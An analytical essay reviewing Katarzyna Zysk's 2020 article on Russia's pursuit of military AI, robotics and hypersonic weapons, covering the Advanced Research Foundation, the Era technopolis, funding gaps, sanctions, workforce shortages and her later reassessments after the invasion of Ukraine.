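# Katarzyna Zysk on Russian military AI and the "fourth industrial revolution"

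## The article and the Russian innovation system it describes, 2012 to 2020

Katarzyna Zysk, a specialist on the Russian armed forces, is a professor at the Norwegian Institute for Defence Studies, a research centre in Oslo within Norway's defence university college. In December 2020 she published "Defence innovation and the 4th industrial revolution in Russia" in the *Journal of Strategic Studies*. The article covers Russia's pursuit of artificial intelligence (AI), robotics, hypersonic missiles and other new military technology, and whether Russia could compete in these fields with the United States and China, which have far more money to spend. It appeared fourteen months before the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, so the agencies, campuses and plans it describes had not yet been tested in a large war.

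Zysk joined the Norwegian Institute for Defence Studies in 2007, a year after her doctorate on NATO enlargement, and was its deputy director from 2017 to 2021, according to the institute's staff page, *Katarzyna Zysk*. Her research has centred on Russian military strategy, including nuclear weapons, the navy and the Arctic. She works in Russian, the language of most of her evidence.

The article came out of a project that Zysk led from March 2018 to May 2021. The Norwegian Institute for Defence Studies' project page, *Defence Innovation and the 4th Industrial Revolution*, lists the companion papers in the journal's special issue: Zoe Stanley-Lockman on the American armed services, Elsa Kania on China, Yoram Evron on Israel, Magnus Petersson on Scandinavia, and two broader papers on military revolutions and on sea power. Stanley-Lockman found the American services using several innovation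 models at once, while Kania described a Chinese strategy of "military-civil fusion" directed by the state.

Zysk asks three questions about Russia. The first is what strategies it uses to pursue breakthrough technology, and whether the effort has changed its habit of running innovation from the top. The second is how far the new technology strengthens both symmetric competition (matching a rival's weapons in kind) and asymmetric competition (targeting the rival's weak points by other, usually cheaper means). The third is what this means for Russia's standing among the great powers. The first half of the article addresses the first question.

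Zysk uses only open sources: government documents, published interviews with officials and officers, military journals, and both pro-government and independent newspapers. She acknowledges that the armed forces classify many projects in their early phases, and that officials show off some programmes mainly to impress foreign audiences, with results that fall short of the rhetoric. To compensate, she checked unrelated sources against each other. This works less well for the newest institutions, because much of what she reports about them comes from the defence ministry's website, which is better evidence of what the ministry intended than of what its laboratories achieved.

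### What the terms cover

The "fourth industrial revolution", or 4IR, is a loose label. The short definition in Routledge's *Defence Innovation and the 4th Industrial Revolution*, the book edition of the special issue, centres on AI, robotics, nanotechnologies and autonomous systems. Zysk adds big data, quantum computing, additive manufacturing (industrial 3D printing), hypersonic weapons, which manoeuvre at more than five times the speed of sound, and a Russian category called "weapons based on new physical principles", which includes lasers and electromagnetic devices. Because the label covers so much, any overall grade for Russia is hard to interpret. Its hypersonic missiles continued a line of work in which it had long excelled, but its own government admitted to being behind in AI.

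Zysk follows Adam Grissom, a scholar of defence innovation, in using the term only for a change that is significant in scope, alters how armed forces operate and substantially raises their effectiveness in battle. A prototype or a new research campus does not meet that standard.

Russian military writers also distinguish automation from what they call "intellectualization". Fink (2021), in *Russian Thinking on the Role of AI in Future Warfare*, traced the distinction through an article by V. M. Burenok, a retired major general who heads the Russian Academy of Rocket and Artillery Sciences. An automated system follows rules written in advance, while an "intellectualized" one learns, adapts and makes decisions from incomplete information, including in situations for which it has no algorithm. Burenok's example was the command of troops. He argued that combat situations do not repeat themselves,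 so nobody can write algorithms for all of them, and automated command systems can only prepare information for the commander. A weapon with one narrow task, by contrast, is much easier to program.

He also complained that it had become fashionable in the Russian press to call almost anything with a few programmed commands "AI". Russian accounts now describe even the Granit anti-ship missile, which entered service in 1983, as having AI algorithms. In *Russian Perceptions of Military AI, Automation, and Autonomy* (2022), Nadibaidze judged Russia relatively better at automated and remotely controlled weapons than at integrating machine learning. A Russian announcement of an "AI" weapon could therefore refer to quite old technology.

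### Why Moscow thought it had to compete

In July 2012 Dmitry Rogozin, the deputy prime minister in charge of the arms industry, argued that after twenty years of stagnation Russia would struggle to catch up with Western weapons "the ordinary way", but that breakthrough technology could let it skip some stages. Alexander Golts (2012) had already mocked this hope in The Moscow Times that April, writing that officials were treating a research agency that did not yet exist as a magic wand. Rogozin was the agency's chief promoter, so he was arguing partly for his own project.

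Zysk thinks the worry behind it was real, though, and predated Rogozin. Soviet strategists had written about a "military-technical revolution", in which new technology sharply changes the character of war. On this view, it is dangerous to let a rival get there first, because the rival may find a way of winning that one cannot counter. Gennady Osipov, who directed AI work at an institute of the Russian Academy of Sciences, was among those who feared that AI could give an adversary victory before a conflict had officially begun. President Vladimir Putin told parliament in March 2018 that those who failed to ride the technological wave would drown in it. Zysk concludes that Moscow saw joining the race as more a necessity than a choice.

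The government also expected defence research to boost the civilian economy. In September 2016, Putin ordered the arms industry to raise the civilian and dual-use share of its output from 16.8% to 30% by 2025 and 50% by 2030.

Nadibaidze adds less dramatic motives. Russia has an enormous border to patrol and a shrinking number of soldiers, and cameras, sensors and drones can replace some of them. She also stresses prestige. Russian leaders see AI, like nuclear weapons and space flight, as something a great power must have. Analysts at CNA, a research centre that works for the US Navy, likewise wrote that the Russian leadership treats the ability to innovate as a hallmark of a great power, in a summary that appears in the Naval Postgraduate School's *AI and Autonomy in Russia*. Prestige can conflict with usefulness, because a robot that looks good on television adds to Russia's prestige even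 if it isn't useful.

### How the model works

Russian military innovation starts at the top. Zysk draws on the work of Theo Farrell and Terry Terriff, who name three forces that make armed forces change: pressure from senior leaders, imitation of other militaries, and an outside shock. In Russia she found plenty of the first two and little of the third. The public sector accounted for roughly 70% of the economy, and under Putin the state had gathered whole industries, such as shipbuilding and aircraft, into single corporations. Military bureaucracies also tend to resist change until someone forces it on them.

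The next step is to copy foreign models. Russian leaders compared their new defence research agency to DARPA, the Pentagon agency that funds speculative military research. They had earlier promoted Skolkovo, a civilian technology centre, as a Russian Silicon Valley. Other observers saw Chinese influence in how Russia placed technology parks beside military universities. The state then founds research centres based on these models and invites universities and companies to take part, because much of the technology it wants, especially AI, comes from outside the arms industry.

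### The Advanced Research Foundation

Putin signed the law creating the Advanced Research Foundation (FPI in its Russian initials) on 16 October 2012. Its job was to sponsor high-risk research that might lead to breakthroughs in defence technology, according to RIA Novosti's *Putin Signs 'DARPA' Future Research Fund Bill* (2012). The drone news site UAS Vision reported that about 100 staff would manage around 150 projects, and that the state would keep the rights to all resulting intellectual property.

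The FPI's early ambitions included autonomous robots, drones and armoured exoskeletons for the "soldier of the future", according to The Moscow Times' *Weapons Research Agency Strives to Rival US Counterpart*. Zysk is unenthusiastic about the first years and points out that others began several of the FPI's most famous projects. Soviet scientists had experimented since the 1980s with liquid breathing, in which a diver's lungs fill with an oxygen-rich fluid. The Rubin design bureau had developed the robots for exploring the seabed. She credits the humanoid robot Fedor to the space corporation Roskosmos, but this is less clear, since the defence publisher Janes (2019) named the FPI as its developer.

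The portfolio later widened to include quantum computing, metal 3D printing, a reusable rocket and automated decision-making. In March 2018 the foundation proposed that Russian work on AI focus on image recognition, speech recognition, the control of autonomous systems, and the maintenance and supply of weapons. The foundation's budget was a small fraction of DARPA's.

Marker, an unmanned ground vehicle that the FPI had been developing since March 2018, best shows the foundation's aims. According to Janes, an operator could control it remotely, or it could work alongside a soldier and take its target from the sight of the soldier's weapon. Its open architecture let engineers add components without rebuilding the machine. Rovery (2019), also writing for Janes, reported on a larger version that could launch a group of small reconnaissance drones, a feature the FPI had tested that October. Further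 trials followed in 2020. Marker was meant to navigate by itself and cooperate with other unmanned machines, which takes it some way towards "intellectualization", but the soldier still chose the target when Marker fired using the weapon's sight. In 2020 it was still experimental, and by Zysk's definition not yet a defence innovation.

### Era

Era was a physical site, unlike the FPI, which funded projects. Putin created this "military innovation technopolis" by decree on 25 June 2018, on the site of a former defence ministry resort at Anapa on the Black Sea. Nikolsky (2018), in *Era Technopolis is the Russian Army’s most ambitious R&D project*, described its three parts: a research cluster, an education cluster for officers, cadets and students, and a production cluster for building prototypes. Mikhail Kovalchuk, president of the Kurchatov Institute, Russia's best-known nuclear research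 centre, took charge of the science.

Colonel Fyodor Dedus, Era's first chief, wanted to develop new equipment in no more than three years. The usual cycle took five to ten, long enough for the electronics to go out of date before the weapon arrived. The ministry hoped to take ideas through to small-scale testing without the usual delays by having scientists, officers and arms manufacturers work side by side. AI was one of Era's many research fields, alongside robotics, small satellites, information security and directed-energy weapons, and Era opened a dedicated AI laboratory in September 2019.

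Eurasia Daily Monitor's *Russian Scientists in Military Uniforms* (2018) listed 18 laboratories, 800 pieces of advanced equipment and about 1,400 apartments in the plans for Era. Zysk gives a target of some 2,000 military scientists, but according to Eurasia Daily Monitor only about 200 of them would be young researchers in uniform, serving in special "scientific companies", and the ministry was also advertising for civilians. Interfax's *Era technopolis to boost development of military systems* quotes Defence Minister Sergei Shoigu as saying, within three months of the decree, that the compound was "already operational", although builders were not due to finish until 2020. Samuel Bendett, a specialist on Russian military technology at the American Foreign Policy Council, suggested a more useful test, which was whether Era would add to the research Russian institutes were already doing and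 give young engineers enough support to produce results, but nobody could answer that in 2020.

### The AI strategy of 2019

On 10 October 2019 Putin approved a national strategy for AI up to 2030. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2020), Russia had until then been almost the only large country without one, and German Gref, the head of the state-owned bank Sberbank, was one of the driving forces behind the document. The bank's leading role suggests that it held much of Russia's AI expertise.

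The strategy's full text is available in English as *On the Development of Artificial Intelligence in the Russian Federation* (2019), translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. It defines AI as technology that simulates human cognitive functions, including learning by itself and finding solutions "without a predetermined algorithm". Burenok would later draw much the same line between automation and true AI. Some of the strategy's goals were extremely ambitious. Russia was to have microprocessors as fast and energy-efficient as any in the world by 2024, and to end its shortage of AI specialists by 2030. Many of the other 2024 targets were only for a "significant increase" in, for example, scientific articles or trained people, and the strategy left the government to set the figures later.

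The strategy lists national security among its aims but does not mention the armed forces. One of its principles rules out using AI to harm people intentionally, which could hardly apply to a weapon. It is a civilian and economic plan, and its military importance is indirect. Public authorities get priority access to the datasets that the strategy calls for, and Zysk expected the state to exploit that access. The armed forces would have to draw on whatever talent, data and computing power the civilian effort produced. The Carnegie Endowment saw no chance of Russia catching up with the United States and China even if AI became its highest priority, but thought Russia could lead in certain areas.

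### How far the private sector was involved

The Soviet Union had already brought researchers and laboratories together in *naukogrady*, or science cities, some of which survive. Zysk saw the private sector's involvement as new. Military research had traditionally stayed separate from business, but the state now wanted the two to cooperate under its control.

Russia had some talented developers to draw on. NTechLab's face-recognition algorithm won an international competition in 2015, VisionLabs sold similar technology to banks and shops, and a laboratory at the Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology earned a place in Amazon's 2019 contest for conversational programs. The authorities set up consortia to connect such developers with universities and with the military and security services. Universities also let students work on projects for corporate partners, including Sberbank, Russian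 Railways, the power-grid operator Rosseti, the oil company Gazprom Neft and the telecoms operator MTS. Eurasia Daily Monitor's *Russia Adopts National Strategy for Development of Artificial Intelligence* reports that Putin called for a partnership between the state and large companies when he unveiled the AI strategy. But the state already controlled all of the five partners named here except MTS.

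Era's own figures support this. Officially, 80% of its 257 partner organisations were enterprises of the military-industrial complex, 18% were scientific institutions and 2% were non-profit bodies, or roughly 206, 46 and five organisations respectively. These groups account for all the partners, which leaves no room for a technology company from outside the defence business. The figures don't show how much work each partner did, and the 80% would include any privately owned arms makers. Even so, the large majority of Era's partners were firms that the defence ministry would have dealt with anyway. The army and civilian AI developers may have been cooperating through the consortia, but they had barely begun to do so at Era, the military's flagship campus.

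Era's terms may help explain this. Major General Roman Kordyukov, a defence ministry research official, said in 2018 that Era's work did not involve commercialisation, although Nikolsky understood that this would eventually become a goal. The ministry had also claimed ownership of every invention made at its research facilities, according to Eurasia Daily Monitor. A start-up with a face-recognition program to sell therefore had little commercial reason to take it to Anapa. Eurasia Daily Monitor's commentator compared Era to a comfortable version of Stalin's *sharashkas*, the prison laboratories where convicted scientists worked for the state. The comparison is too harsh, since people could apply to work at Era and could presumably leave.

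## What held Russia back by 2020, and what the article concluded

The terms for start-ups at Anapa were only one of the obstacles Zysk describes. The others involved research budgets, the supply of foreign parts, the workforce and the wider economy, and some of them made each other worse.

### Money

The FPI received USD 50–60 million a year. DARPA, its American model, received USD 3.4 billion in 2019, or 57 to 68 times as much. In 2017 the FPI's budget fell from 3.8 billion to 3.4 billion roubles, and plans to raise it sharply went unfunded. The decree that created Era also required the FPI to help pay for the campus's main projects. According to Nadibaidze, the foundation was running about 40 projects in 2020, which leaves an average of no more than USD 1.5 million a year for each.

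The dollar comparison exaggerates the gap somewhat. Samuel Bendett objected to such conversions at an event in June 2020, because Russia pays for its weapons and engineers in roubles. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, published his remarks in *Transcript from Russian Advances in Military Automation and AI* (2020). But even if each rouble bought three times as much research as the exchange rate implies, DARPA would still have had around 20 times the FPI's resources. More seriously, the FPI was only one source of money. Bendett said that the cost of unmanned systems was included in the State Armaments Programme, Russia's long-term plan for buying weapons. The ratio compares spending on speculative research, so it is a poor guide to spending on new weapons as a whole.

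### Imported parts

Anatoly Serdyukov, defence minister from 2007 to 2012, tried to make up for some of Russia's backwardness by buying military equipment abroad. He sought Israeli drones, Italian infantry vehicles and French amphibious assault ships, partly so that Russian industry could learn from them. His successor, Sergei Shoigu, largely reversed the policy in 2013. The arms industry had lobbied for this, and the new leadership also feared depending on foreign technology.

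After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, Western sanctions and the freezing of defence cooperation showed how much it still depended on foreign suppliers. It had relied on Ukraine for gas turbine engines, on Germany for diesel power units, and on the United States, France and Germany for electronics in its weapons and satellites. The government started a programme to make substitutes at home and found some components in China. Zysk warned that replacing imports would take time and could mean higher prices, lower quality and accidents during testing. Despite the sanctions, some German material still reached Russian arms makers after 2014.

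Machine learning was especially vulnerable because it needs many fast processors. Nadibaidze found that Russia could not produce enough hardware for modern AI and relied heavily on foreign semiconductors. Bendett reported that the defence ministry was making domestic parts an official requirement for unmanned systems. This requirement might eventually have ended the dependence, but until then it limited designers to what Russian factories could make.

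### People

According to Zysk, 70% of research staff with doctorates in Russia's military-industrial complex were over 60, and about half of those were over 70. Fewer than 4% of specialists were under 30. An adviser to the defence ministry said that more than half of the sector's 1,300 enterprises were short of staff.

Some of this may reflect the Russian academic system, in which the full doctorate is a second, higher degree that scholars usually earn in mid-career. That does less to explain the tiny share of people under 30. A design bureau can keep improving a missile with engineers who have spent their careers on missiles, but few people of that generation trained in machine learning.

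AI specialists were also scarce outside the arms industry. In a 2019 survey cited by Nadibaidze, 69% of businesses reported a shortage of them, so the army had to compete with banks and telecoms companies to recruit them. In a Levada Centre poll in late 2019, more than half of Russians aged 18 to 24 said they were considering moving abroad permanently. Far fewer people emigrate than consider it, but programmers can emigrate more easily than most.

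### The state's hold on the economy

State companies received preferential funding whether or not they innovated, so they had little reason to take risks. Their managers often made decisions for political reasons. Zysk cites an estimate that the companies' labour productivity was more than 30% below the national average. Russia ranked 46th in the Global Innovation Index in 2019, three places lower than in 2016.

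Corruption and red tape slowed existing projects, and weak property rights discouraged new ones because inventors and investors could not be sure of keeping the proceeds. Zysk's examples of companies that the state had taken over, punished or banned include the social network VKontakte and the messaging service Telegram. The president could not create confidence in the courts by decree, as he could a research campus.

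The economy had some strengths. Unemployment was only 4.5%, and the International Monetary Fund approved of the government's macroeconomic policy. Zysk also writes that Russia was slowly diversifying its exports, but by her own figures energy's share rose from 59% in 2017 to 65% in 2018.

### Where AI fitted into military doctrine

Russia's military strategy had already adapted to weakness. In the 1990s its conventional forces declined steeply, and nuclear weapons were the only significant capability it had left. It therefore tried to make the consequences of any attack on it look unacceptable. Its military doctrines of 2000, 2010 and 2014 all allowed it to use nuclear weapons first in a conventional war.

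The modernisation that began in 2008 also gave Russia the option of persuading an opponent that an attack would fail. This "non-nuclear deterrence" rested on accurate long-range conventional missiles, and Shoigu promised to quadruple Russia's strategic non-nuclear weapons by 2021. Zysk doubted that these weapons would soon take over most of the role of nuclear weapons. Russia would have to pay for a great many missiles and a reconnaissance network that could find distant moving targets.

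Russian doctrine also emphasized "information confrontation", the Russian term for the struggle to control information and influence what people think, in peace and war. Sergei Chvarkov, a professor at the Russian Academy of Military Sciences, argued that cyber weapons could sometimes be many times more effective than physical destruction, and that the victim would find it hard to retaliate.

Zysk describes AI as a force multiplier in all of these areas, something that makes existing forces more effective without replacing them. It might guide a nuclear-armed underwater drone, help control air defences or tailor propaganda to its audience. Russia had good reason to want such additions because it could not match American forces in every area, and they were cheaper than new fleets and armies.

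### Why missiles did better than AI

Russia had followed a consistent path of missile development since the 1980s, and in December 2019 it announced the deployment of Avangard, a hypersonic glide vehicle. A rocket lifts the vehicle and releases it, and it then glides towards its target. Ordinary ballistic missiles are also hypersonic, but a glide vehicle can turn towards targets hundreds of kilometres to either side of its original path, so the defender learns very late where it is going. Two other missiles, the air-launched Kinzhal and the cruise missile Tsirkon, were at an advanced stage of development.

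Zysk considered Russia a world leader in this field, but the value of that lead is less clear. Putin wanted weapons that could defeat American missile defences, but some experts thought he was solving a problem that did not exist. Zysk also warned that if such missiles carried conventional warheads, they could make striking first more attractive in a crisis.

Russia admittedly lagged in AI. A missile programme suits a centralised state because it has one customer, a few experienced design bureaus and an obvious test of success. AI depends much more on young programmers, imported processors and private investment, which Russia lacked. Private investment in Russian AI fell by almost a quarter in 2020, according to Nadibaidze.

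She also reports that Russia accounted for about 2% of the world's robotics patents between 2005 and 2019 but 17% of those for military robotics. The state could evidently push researchers into military robotics even where civilian industry was weak, although a patent doesn't show that a robot works.

### The drone gap

Drones show the extent and limits of this concentrated effort. Bendett put the Russian fleet at about 140 in 2012 and more than 2,000 in 2020. Most of the growth was in fairly simple reconnaissance aircraft such as the Orlan-10, which cost around USD 100,000 each. As of May 2020, Russia had no strike drones in service, which Zysk calls a major vulnerability. The heavy Okhotnik and Altius were in testing, and Bendett expected long-range combat drones to arrive at least a few years late.

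Russia lagged more in bringing new systems into regular service than in experimenting with them. It had tried out combat drones in Syria, where later press reports credited one model, the Orion, with strikes.

Zysk's figure for drone spending does not help explain the delay, because either the dollar or the rouble amount must be wrong. She equates more than USD 900 million with about 5 billion roubles, but at 2013 exchange rates 5 billion roubles were worth only about USD 160 million.

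### The verdict

Zysk concluded that Russia was unlikely to become a global leader in 4IR technology. By 2020 the new technology had gradually improved Russia's forces but had not changed the character of Russian warfare. Even so, she thought Russia had shown it could put some advances to use quickly. Combined with older weapons, these advances might give it "a sharpened edge on the battlefield", though perhaps not the decisive advantage its leaders wanted.

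Zysk added a condition from Robert Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, who had argued that the best technology is not enough unless armed forces find the right concepts, doctrine and organisation for it. She left open whether Russia could do this.

Bendett's account of Syria suggests that it sometimes could. Russian drones flew more sorties there than crewed aircraft did, finding targets and correcting artillery fire. Arms makers sent representatives to Syria, where they repaired and altered equipment. The army formed at least 40 drone companies and attached some drones to artillery brigades. Drones changed how the forces operated, and they were cheap aircraft under human control. This supports Zysk's argument about incremental gains better than most of her AI examples do, although few of Russia's opponents in Syria could interfere with its drones.

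Zysk also expected ethical concerns to do little to slow Russian military AI. In its 2019 strategy, Russia promised ethical rules but warned against too much regulation, and it had rejected an international body that could restrict autonomous weapons. She thought weak privacy protections would also help Russia by making data easier to collect. That advantage is probably smaller than it sounds, because records of Russian citizens are of little use for training a drone to recognise a tank.

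Nadibaidze disagrees in part. She found debate among Russian experts and officials, some of whom did not trust machines to make important decisions. A famous precedent for their view was Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 correctly judged a satellite warning of nuclear attack to be a false alarm. At the United Nations, Russia opposed new rules on autonomous weapons but accepted the need for human control. None of this shows that ethical objections had stopped a Russian weapons programme, so it doesn't refute Zysk's prediction. Military caution about unreliable machines may have held Russia back more than ethical objections did.

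### How much of the AI was AI?

According to Zysk, AI was already having an operational effect in 2020. Her examples are much less convincing by Burenok's standard, which requires a system that learns.

Zysk's nuclear example is Poseidon, a nuclear-powered underwater drone with a nuclear warhead. Mönch's *POSEIDON Reported to Have 2MT Warhead* explains that it has to operate without a remote pilot because control signals do not travel well through water. But operating alone does not require learning. Modern Diplomacy's *Poseidon Torpedo* (2025) describes a weapon that would follow a pre-programmed course, which is automation and would be enough to reach a port or a coastal city. Zysk also lists aircraft carrier groups as likely targets. Finding a moving fleet would require far more capable software, and she offers no evidence that Poseidon could do it.

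Too few technical details about Poseidon are public to rule out some machine learning on board. But Ifri (2026), a French research institute, says the shift from automation to autonomy under water is still at an early stage. Poseidon was also years from service in 2020. Putin announced a successful test in October 2025, according to The War Zone's *Powered Test Of Poseidon Nuclear Torpedo, Putin Claims* (2025).

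Zysk's example from information confrontation had at least been used in combat. Russian drones imitated mobile phone masts in eastern Ukraine and Syria so operators could send demoralising messages to enemy soldiers. *#MinskMonitor* (2018), by DFRLab, the Atlantic Council's digital research unit, describes one such system, Leer-3. Its Orlan-10 drones jam local phone towers, then take their place and send text, audio or video to nearby phones. This is electronic warfare, and none of these steps requires machine learning. An algorithm could in principle use data from captured or intercepted phones to tailor messages to each soldier, but Zysk does not show that one did.

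The air-defence example has the same weakness. Zysk cites a 2018 report in the newspaper *Izvestia* as a sign that AI might control the S-300, S-400 and Pantsir missile systems, but Nadibaidze cites the same report as an example of increased automation.

Vityaz and Marker were more plausible cases. The defence ministry said that Vityaz, an underwater vehicle that reached the bottom of the Mariana Trench in 2020, used AI to navigate and solve problems by itself. But Vityaz was an exploration vehicle and Marker was an experiment, while the drones in everyday military use were still remotely controlled. The evidence available in 2020 therefore supports Zysk's claim that Russia was experimenting with AI, but not her claim that AI already multiplied the strength of its forces.

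China's labels for its weapons, like Russia's, were hard to check. Kania (2020), in *"AI Weapons" in Chinese Military Innovation*, found that the Chinese weapons advertised as "intelligentized" built on existing strengths in drones and missiles, and that their sophistication was difficult to evaluate.

### Could the verdict be wrong?

Zysk wrote that Russian progress had been incremental but that a breakthrough could not be ruled out. This forecast is nearly impossible to refute, since it fits both slow progress and a sudden leap. The claim that new systems "may" provide an edge has the same problem. Her caution was reasonable when so much of the evidence was secret, but it makes the article's forecasts hard to test against later events.

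Other parts of the article's argument are easier to test. If the constraints mattered as much as Zysk argued, complex weapons should have arrived late and in small numbers, and Russia should have remained dependent on foreign electronics. Her definition of innovation is also strict enough that a new system can clearly fail to meet it.

Because Zysk hedged her conclusions, readers could make them sound stronger. The Australian Army Research Centre's *Evolving Geo-strategic Dynamics* (2021) mentions Russia's difficulties but credits the country with a "strong ability to experiment", whereas Zysk wrote only of an ability. The summary also repeats her statement that Russia was creating systems that combined AI, autonomy and quantum computing. Quantum computing was still very far from battlefield use, as the FPI was researching the basic components of a quantum computer.

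### Russia beside the United States and China

Other papers in the special issue help show which of Russia's problems mattered most. China also directed innovation from the top, so central control alone cannot explain why Russia lagged. But China could draw on a large commercial technology sector and its supply chains, while Russia was trying to build links with a much smaller one. According to Stanley-Lockman, the American military services had far more money than Russia and still got uneven results from their innovation models. Evron attributed Israel's success partly to the close relationship between its army and its private technology companies. Money and ties to commercial developers both mattered, and Russia was weak in both.

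RSIS (2021), a school of international studies in Singapore, saw the military contest over 4IR technology as mainly between the United States and China, but thought smaller states could "cherry-pick" technologies, such as armed drones, to gain an asymmetric advantage. Russia, as Zysk describes it, resembled these smaller states in its approach to AI, although it also had a vast nuclear arsenal and a lead in hypersonic missiles.

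She therefore questioned whether Russia needed to lead. A state needs better technology than its rivals to dominate them everywhere, but it can manage with less if it wants to deter them or make a war near its own borders too damaging for them. In 2020 Russia's artillery, missiles and jamming equipment were already dangerous, and modest improvements in finding targets could make them more so, even if Russia's position among AI powers did not improve.

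## Zysk's reassessments, from 2021 through the invasion of Ukraine

Zysk returned to the subject in September 2021, five months before the invasion. She wrote the chapter on military research in *Advanced military technology in Russia* (2021), a report by Bendett, Boulègue and colleagues from Chatham House, a foreign-policy institute in London. Overall, she still judged that new technology was changing Russia's forces only gradually.

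As an example of waste, Zysk cited Colonel Vyacheslav Presnukhin, who ran the defence ministry's innovation directorate. He said in 2014 that industry had begun by building large numbers of robots without considering what the armed forces needed. Most were of little use. The directorate later began asking commanders what they needed and sending its own staff to exercises. Zysk also cited Leonid Gokhberg, who studies innovation at Moscow's Higher School of Economics. He blamed Russia's stagnation more on poor use of money than on a lack of it. If he is right, the huge gap between the budgets of the FPI and DARPA explains less of that stagnation than it seems to.

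Zysk had also become more skeptical of hypersonic missiles. She noted that they fly no faster than existing ballistic missiles and that conventional sensors can detect them for most of their flight. She warned against assuming that Russia would keep copying American projects, since its own experiments might lead in a different direction.

Her list of partners shows that Era was a little more open to civilian business than the ministry's percentages suggest. The ministry's breakdown had no category for ordinary technology companies, but alongside arms makers such as Kalashnikov and Sukhoi she lists Hevel, which makes solar panels, the supercomputer producer Niagara, the cybersecurity company Rostelecom-Solar and SearchInform, which sells risk-management products. Either the ministry had counted such firms as defence enterprises or they joined later.

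In May 2022, three months into the war, she published *Is Russia a threat in emerging and disruptive technologies?*, a short policy brief for the NATO Defense College in Rome. Zysk (2022) wrote that Russian leaders saw the technological competition in existential terms. The next year she published her fullest reassessment, *High Hopes Amid Hard Realities* (2023), a study for the Defense AI Observatory at the Helmut Schmidt University in Hamburg, which she updated in 2024.

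### New offices, same model

By 2023 the state had added several more institutions. The defence ministry set up an AI department in 2021 to strengthen its role in putting the technology to practical use. Its head, Vasily Yelistratov, wanted a database of promising AI technologies, and Era was to test the projects that passed the department's assessment. In September 2022 the government opened a National Centre for the Development of Artificial Intelligence to help carry out the 2019 strategy. Russian media reported that nearly 9,500 organisations had taken part in creating it, which seems too many for all of them to have been active partners.

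In July 2022, the ministry also adopted a concept for developing and using weapons with AI. Zysk thought the document was classified, and repeated this in 2024. But Bendett, in CNAS's *The Role of AI in Russia’s Confrontation with the West* (2024), reports that Russia made it public at the United Nations in March 2023.

Progress at Era was slower. The ministry had planned to move 20 of its scientific companies, the units of conscripted graduates, to the campus by 2020, but Zysk found that it had moved only eight by 2022. She had already counted eight in her Chatham House chapter in March 2021, so the war cannot explain the shortfall. The ministry hoped that these conscripts would stay on as officers or civilian researchers, and offered staff housing by the sea. It needed them partly because it paid so badly. According to Riddle's *Artificial intelligence in the Russian army*, the ministry's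 main research institute in this field advertised for an applied mathematician at 30,000–40,000 roubles a month (about USD 400–540).

The innovation directorate said in September 2022 that it was supporting more than 500 projects, with 222 due for completion that year. These figures don't measure how many of the results reached soldiers. Zysk was sceptical of the whole approach. Russia was imitating American cooperation between the armed forces and civilian developers, and she saw no evidence that its leaders had considered how differently such cooperation might work under their own political and legal system.

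### The civilian money

Zysk could not give a figure for military AI spending, because Russia keeps it secret and AI is part of so many weapons programmes that its cost would be hard to isolate. She looked instead at civilian plans, including the AI "roadmap" that Sberbank drew up in 2019 and the government revised in December 2022. The yearly averages and percentages below are calculated from her totals, which are in billions of roubles.

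| Plan | Earlier figure | Later figure | Yearly average | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal AI project | 124.8 over four years | 27.7 over four years | 31.2 to 6.9 | −78% |
| Roadmap, state funding | 56.8 over four years | 24.6 over seven years | 14.2 to 3.5 | −75% |
| Roadmap, other funding | 334 over four years | 111 over seven years | 83.5 to 15.9 | −81% |
| Expected market for AI technology | 160 by 2024 | 14 | – | −91% |

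State funding for the roadmap fell by 57% in total. The smaller sum also had to cover a longer period, so annual funding fell by about three-quarters. After inflation, the fall would be even larger.

These cuts had different causes. Russian media reported the reduction in the federal project in August 2020, during the pandemic, 18 months before the invasion and before Zysk's article came out. Only the revised roadmap dates from the war years, and Zysk links it to sanctions. The last row of the table shows a forecast, so some of the 91% may reflect a 2019 forecast that was much too optimistic.

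The third row seems to conflict with Zysk's statement that the state pays for most Russian AI, because in both versions of the roadmap the planners expected several times more money from outside the budget than from within it. But money from outside the budget can come from state-owned companies such as Sberbank, and the planners may never have raised as much as they hoped.

None of this limits military AI. The 2023 budget raised the share going to the armed forces and security services from 24% to about 33%, or 9.5 trillion roubles. About 0.15% of that sum would have covered a year of the roadmap's original state funding. Zysk said it was unclear whether the armed forces had made similar cuts, and the increase gives some reason to doubt that they had.

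### Chips and people

The invasion worsened most of the constraints she had described in 2020. Nvidia, the American company whose graphics processors power many AI products, suspended sales in Russia. Most of the organisations carrying out the federal AI projects came under sanctions.

In January 2023 the Ministry of Digital Development insisted that the new sanctions had not complicated AI work, because most algorithms are open-source and anyone can download and modify them. It admitted that some developers' accounts had been blocked. The ministry had a point about the algorithms, but training a model on new data also takes processors and skilled people. Zysk thought the real situation "rather bleak". German Gref of Sberbank shared some of her pessimism. He expected the departure of foreign companies to hurt innovation because no Russian firm could provide the same competition, and as a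 leading promoter of Russian AI he had little reason to exaggerate the damage.

China was the obvious alternative supplier. Joint AI research had been growing since 2016, but Zysk judged it still fairly limited and increasingly dominated by China. American restrictions on exports to China also reduced what Russia could obtain there. Moscow disliked the idea of a new dependence, but it had few other options and was already buying Chinese electronics and Iranian drones.

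By 2024 she gave more weight to Russia's success in getting around the sanctions. Russia had reportedly doubled its pre-invasion output of missiles and tanks, and in August 2023 Moscow State University opened a supercomputer for training large AI models. The supercomputer is the more relevant example for AI, but its opening does not show when or how Russia got the processors.

Skilled workers were harder to replace. IT specialists left after the invasion, and more left when Putin ordered a mobilisation in September 2022. Zysk does not say how many, so the loss to AI is hard to estimate. The state responded with incentives, simpler rules for hiring foreigners and extensive training. Over 19,000 schoolteachers took an online course in October 2022, and more than 3,000 students enrolled in AI master's programmes that year, but new students could not replace experienced engineers who had moved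 abroad. Zysk doubted that the state's measures would make much difference while the economy was deteriorating and repression was growing.

### Why the war made AI more attractive

Zysk argues that the same war gave Russia stronger reasons to pursue AI. Russia had lost large numbers of soldiers and weapons, and replacing them in kind would be slow and expensive. AI seemed to offer a quicker way to make up for some of the losses by making the remaining forces faster and more accurate.

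Fear also mattered, because the fighting showed what drones could do and face-recognition software was identifying Russian troops. Putin told the defence ministry's leadership in late 2022 that the most effective weapons worked quickly and almost automatically. He wanted drones that could find and strike targets, operate in swarms and eventually send information to every soldier. Improving drones became an "urgent task" for the arms industry in 2023.

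The war could also give Russian developers the data they lacked for training algorithms. Bendett and colleagues had suggested in 2021 that Russia might gain an edge in collecting such data if it could test its systems in combat.

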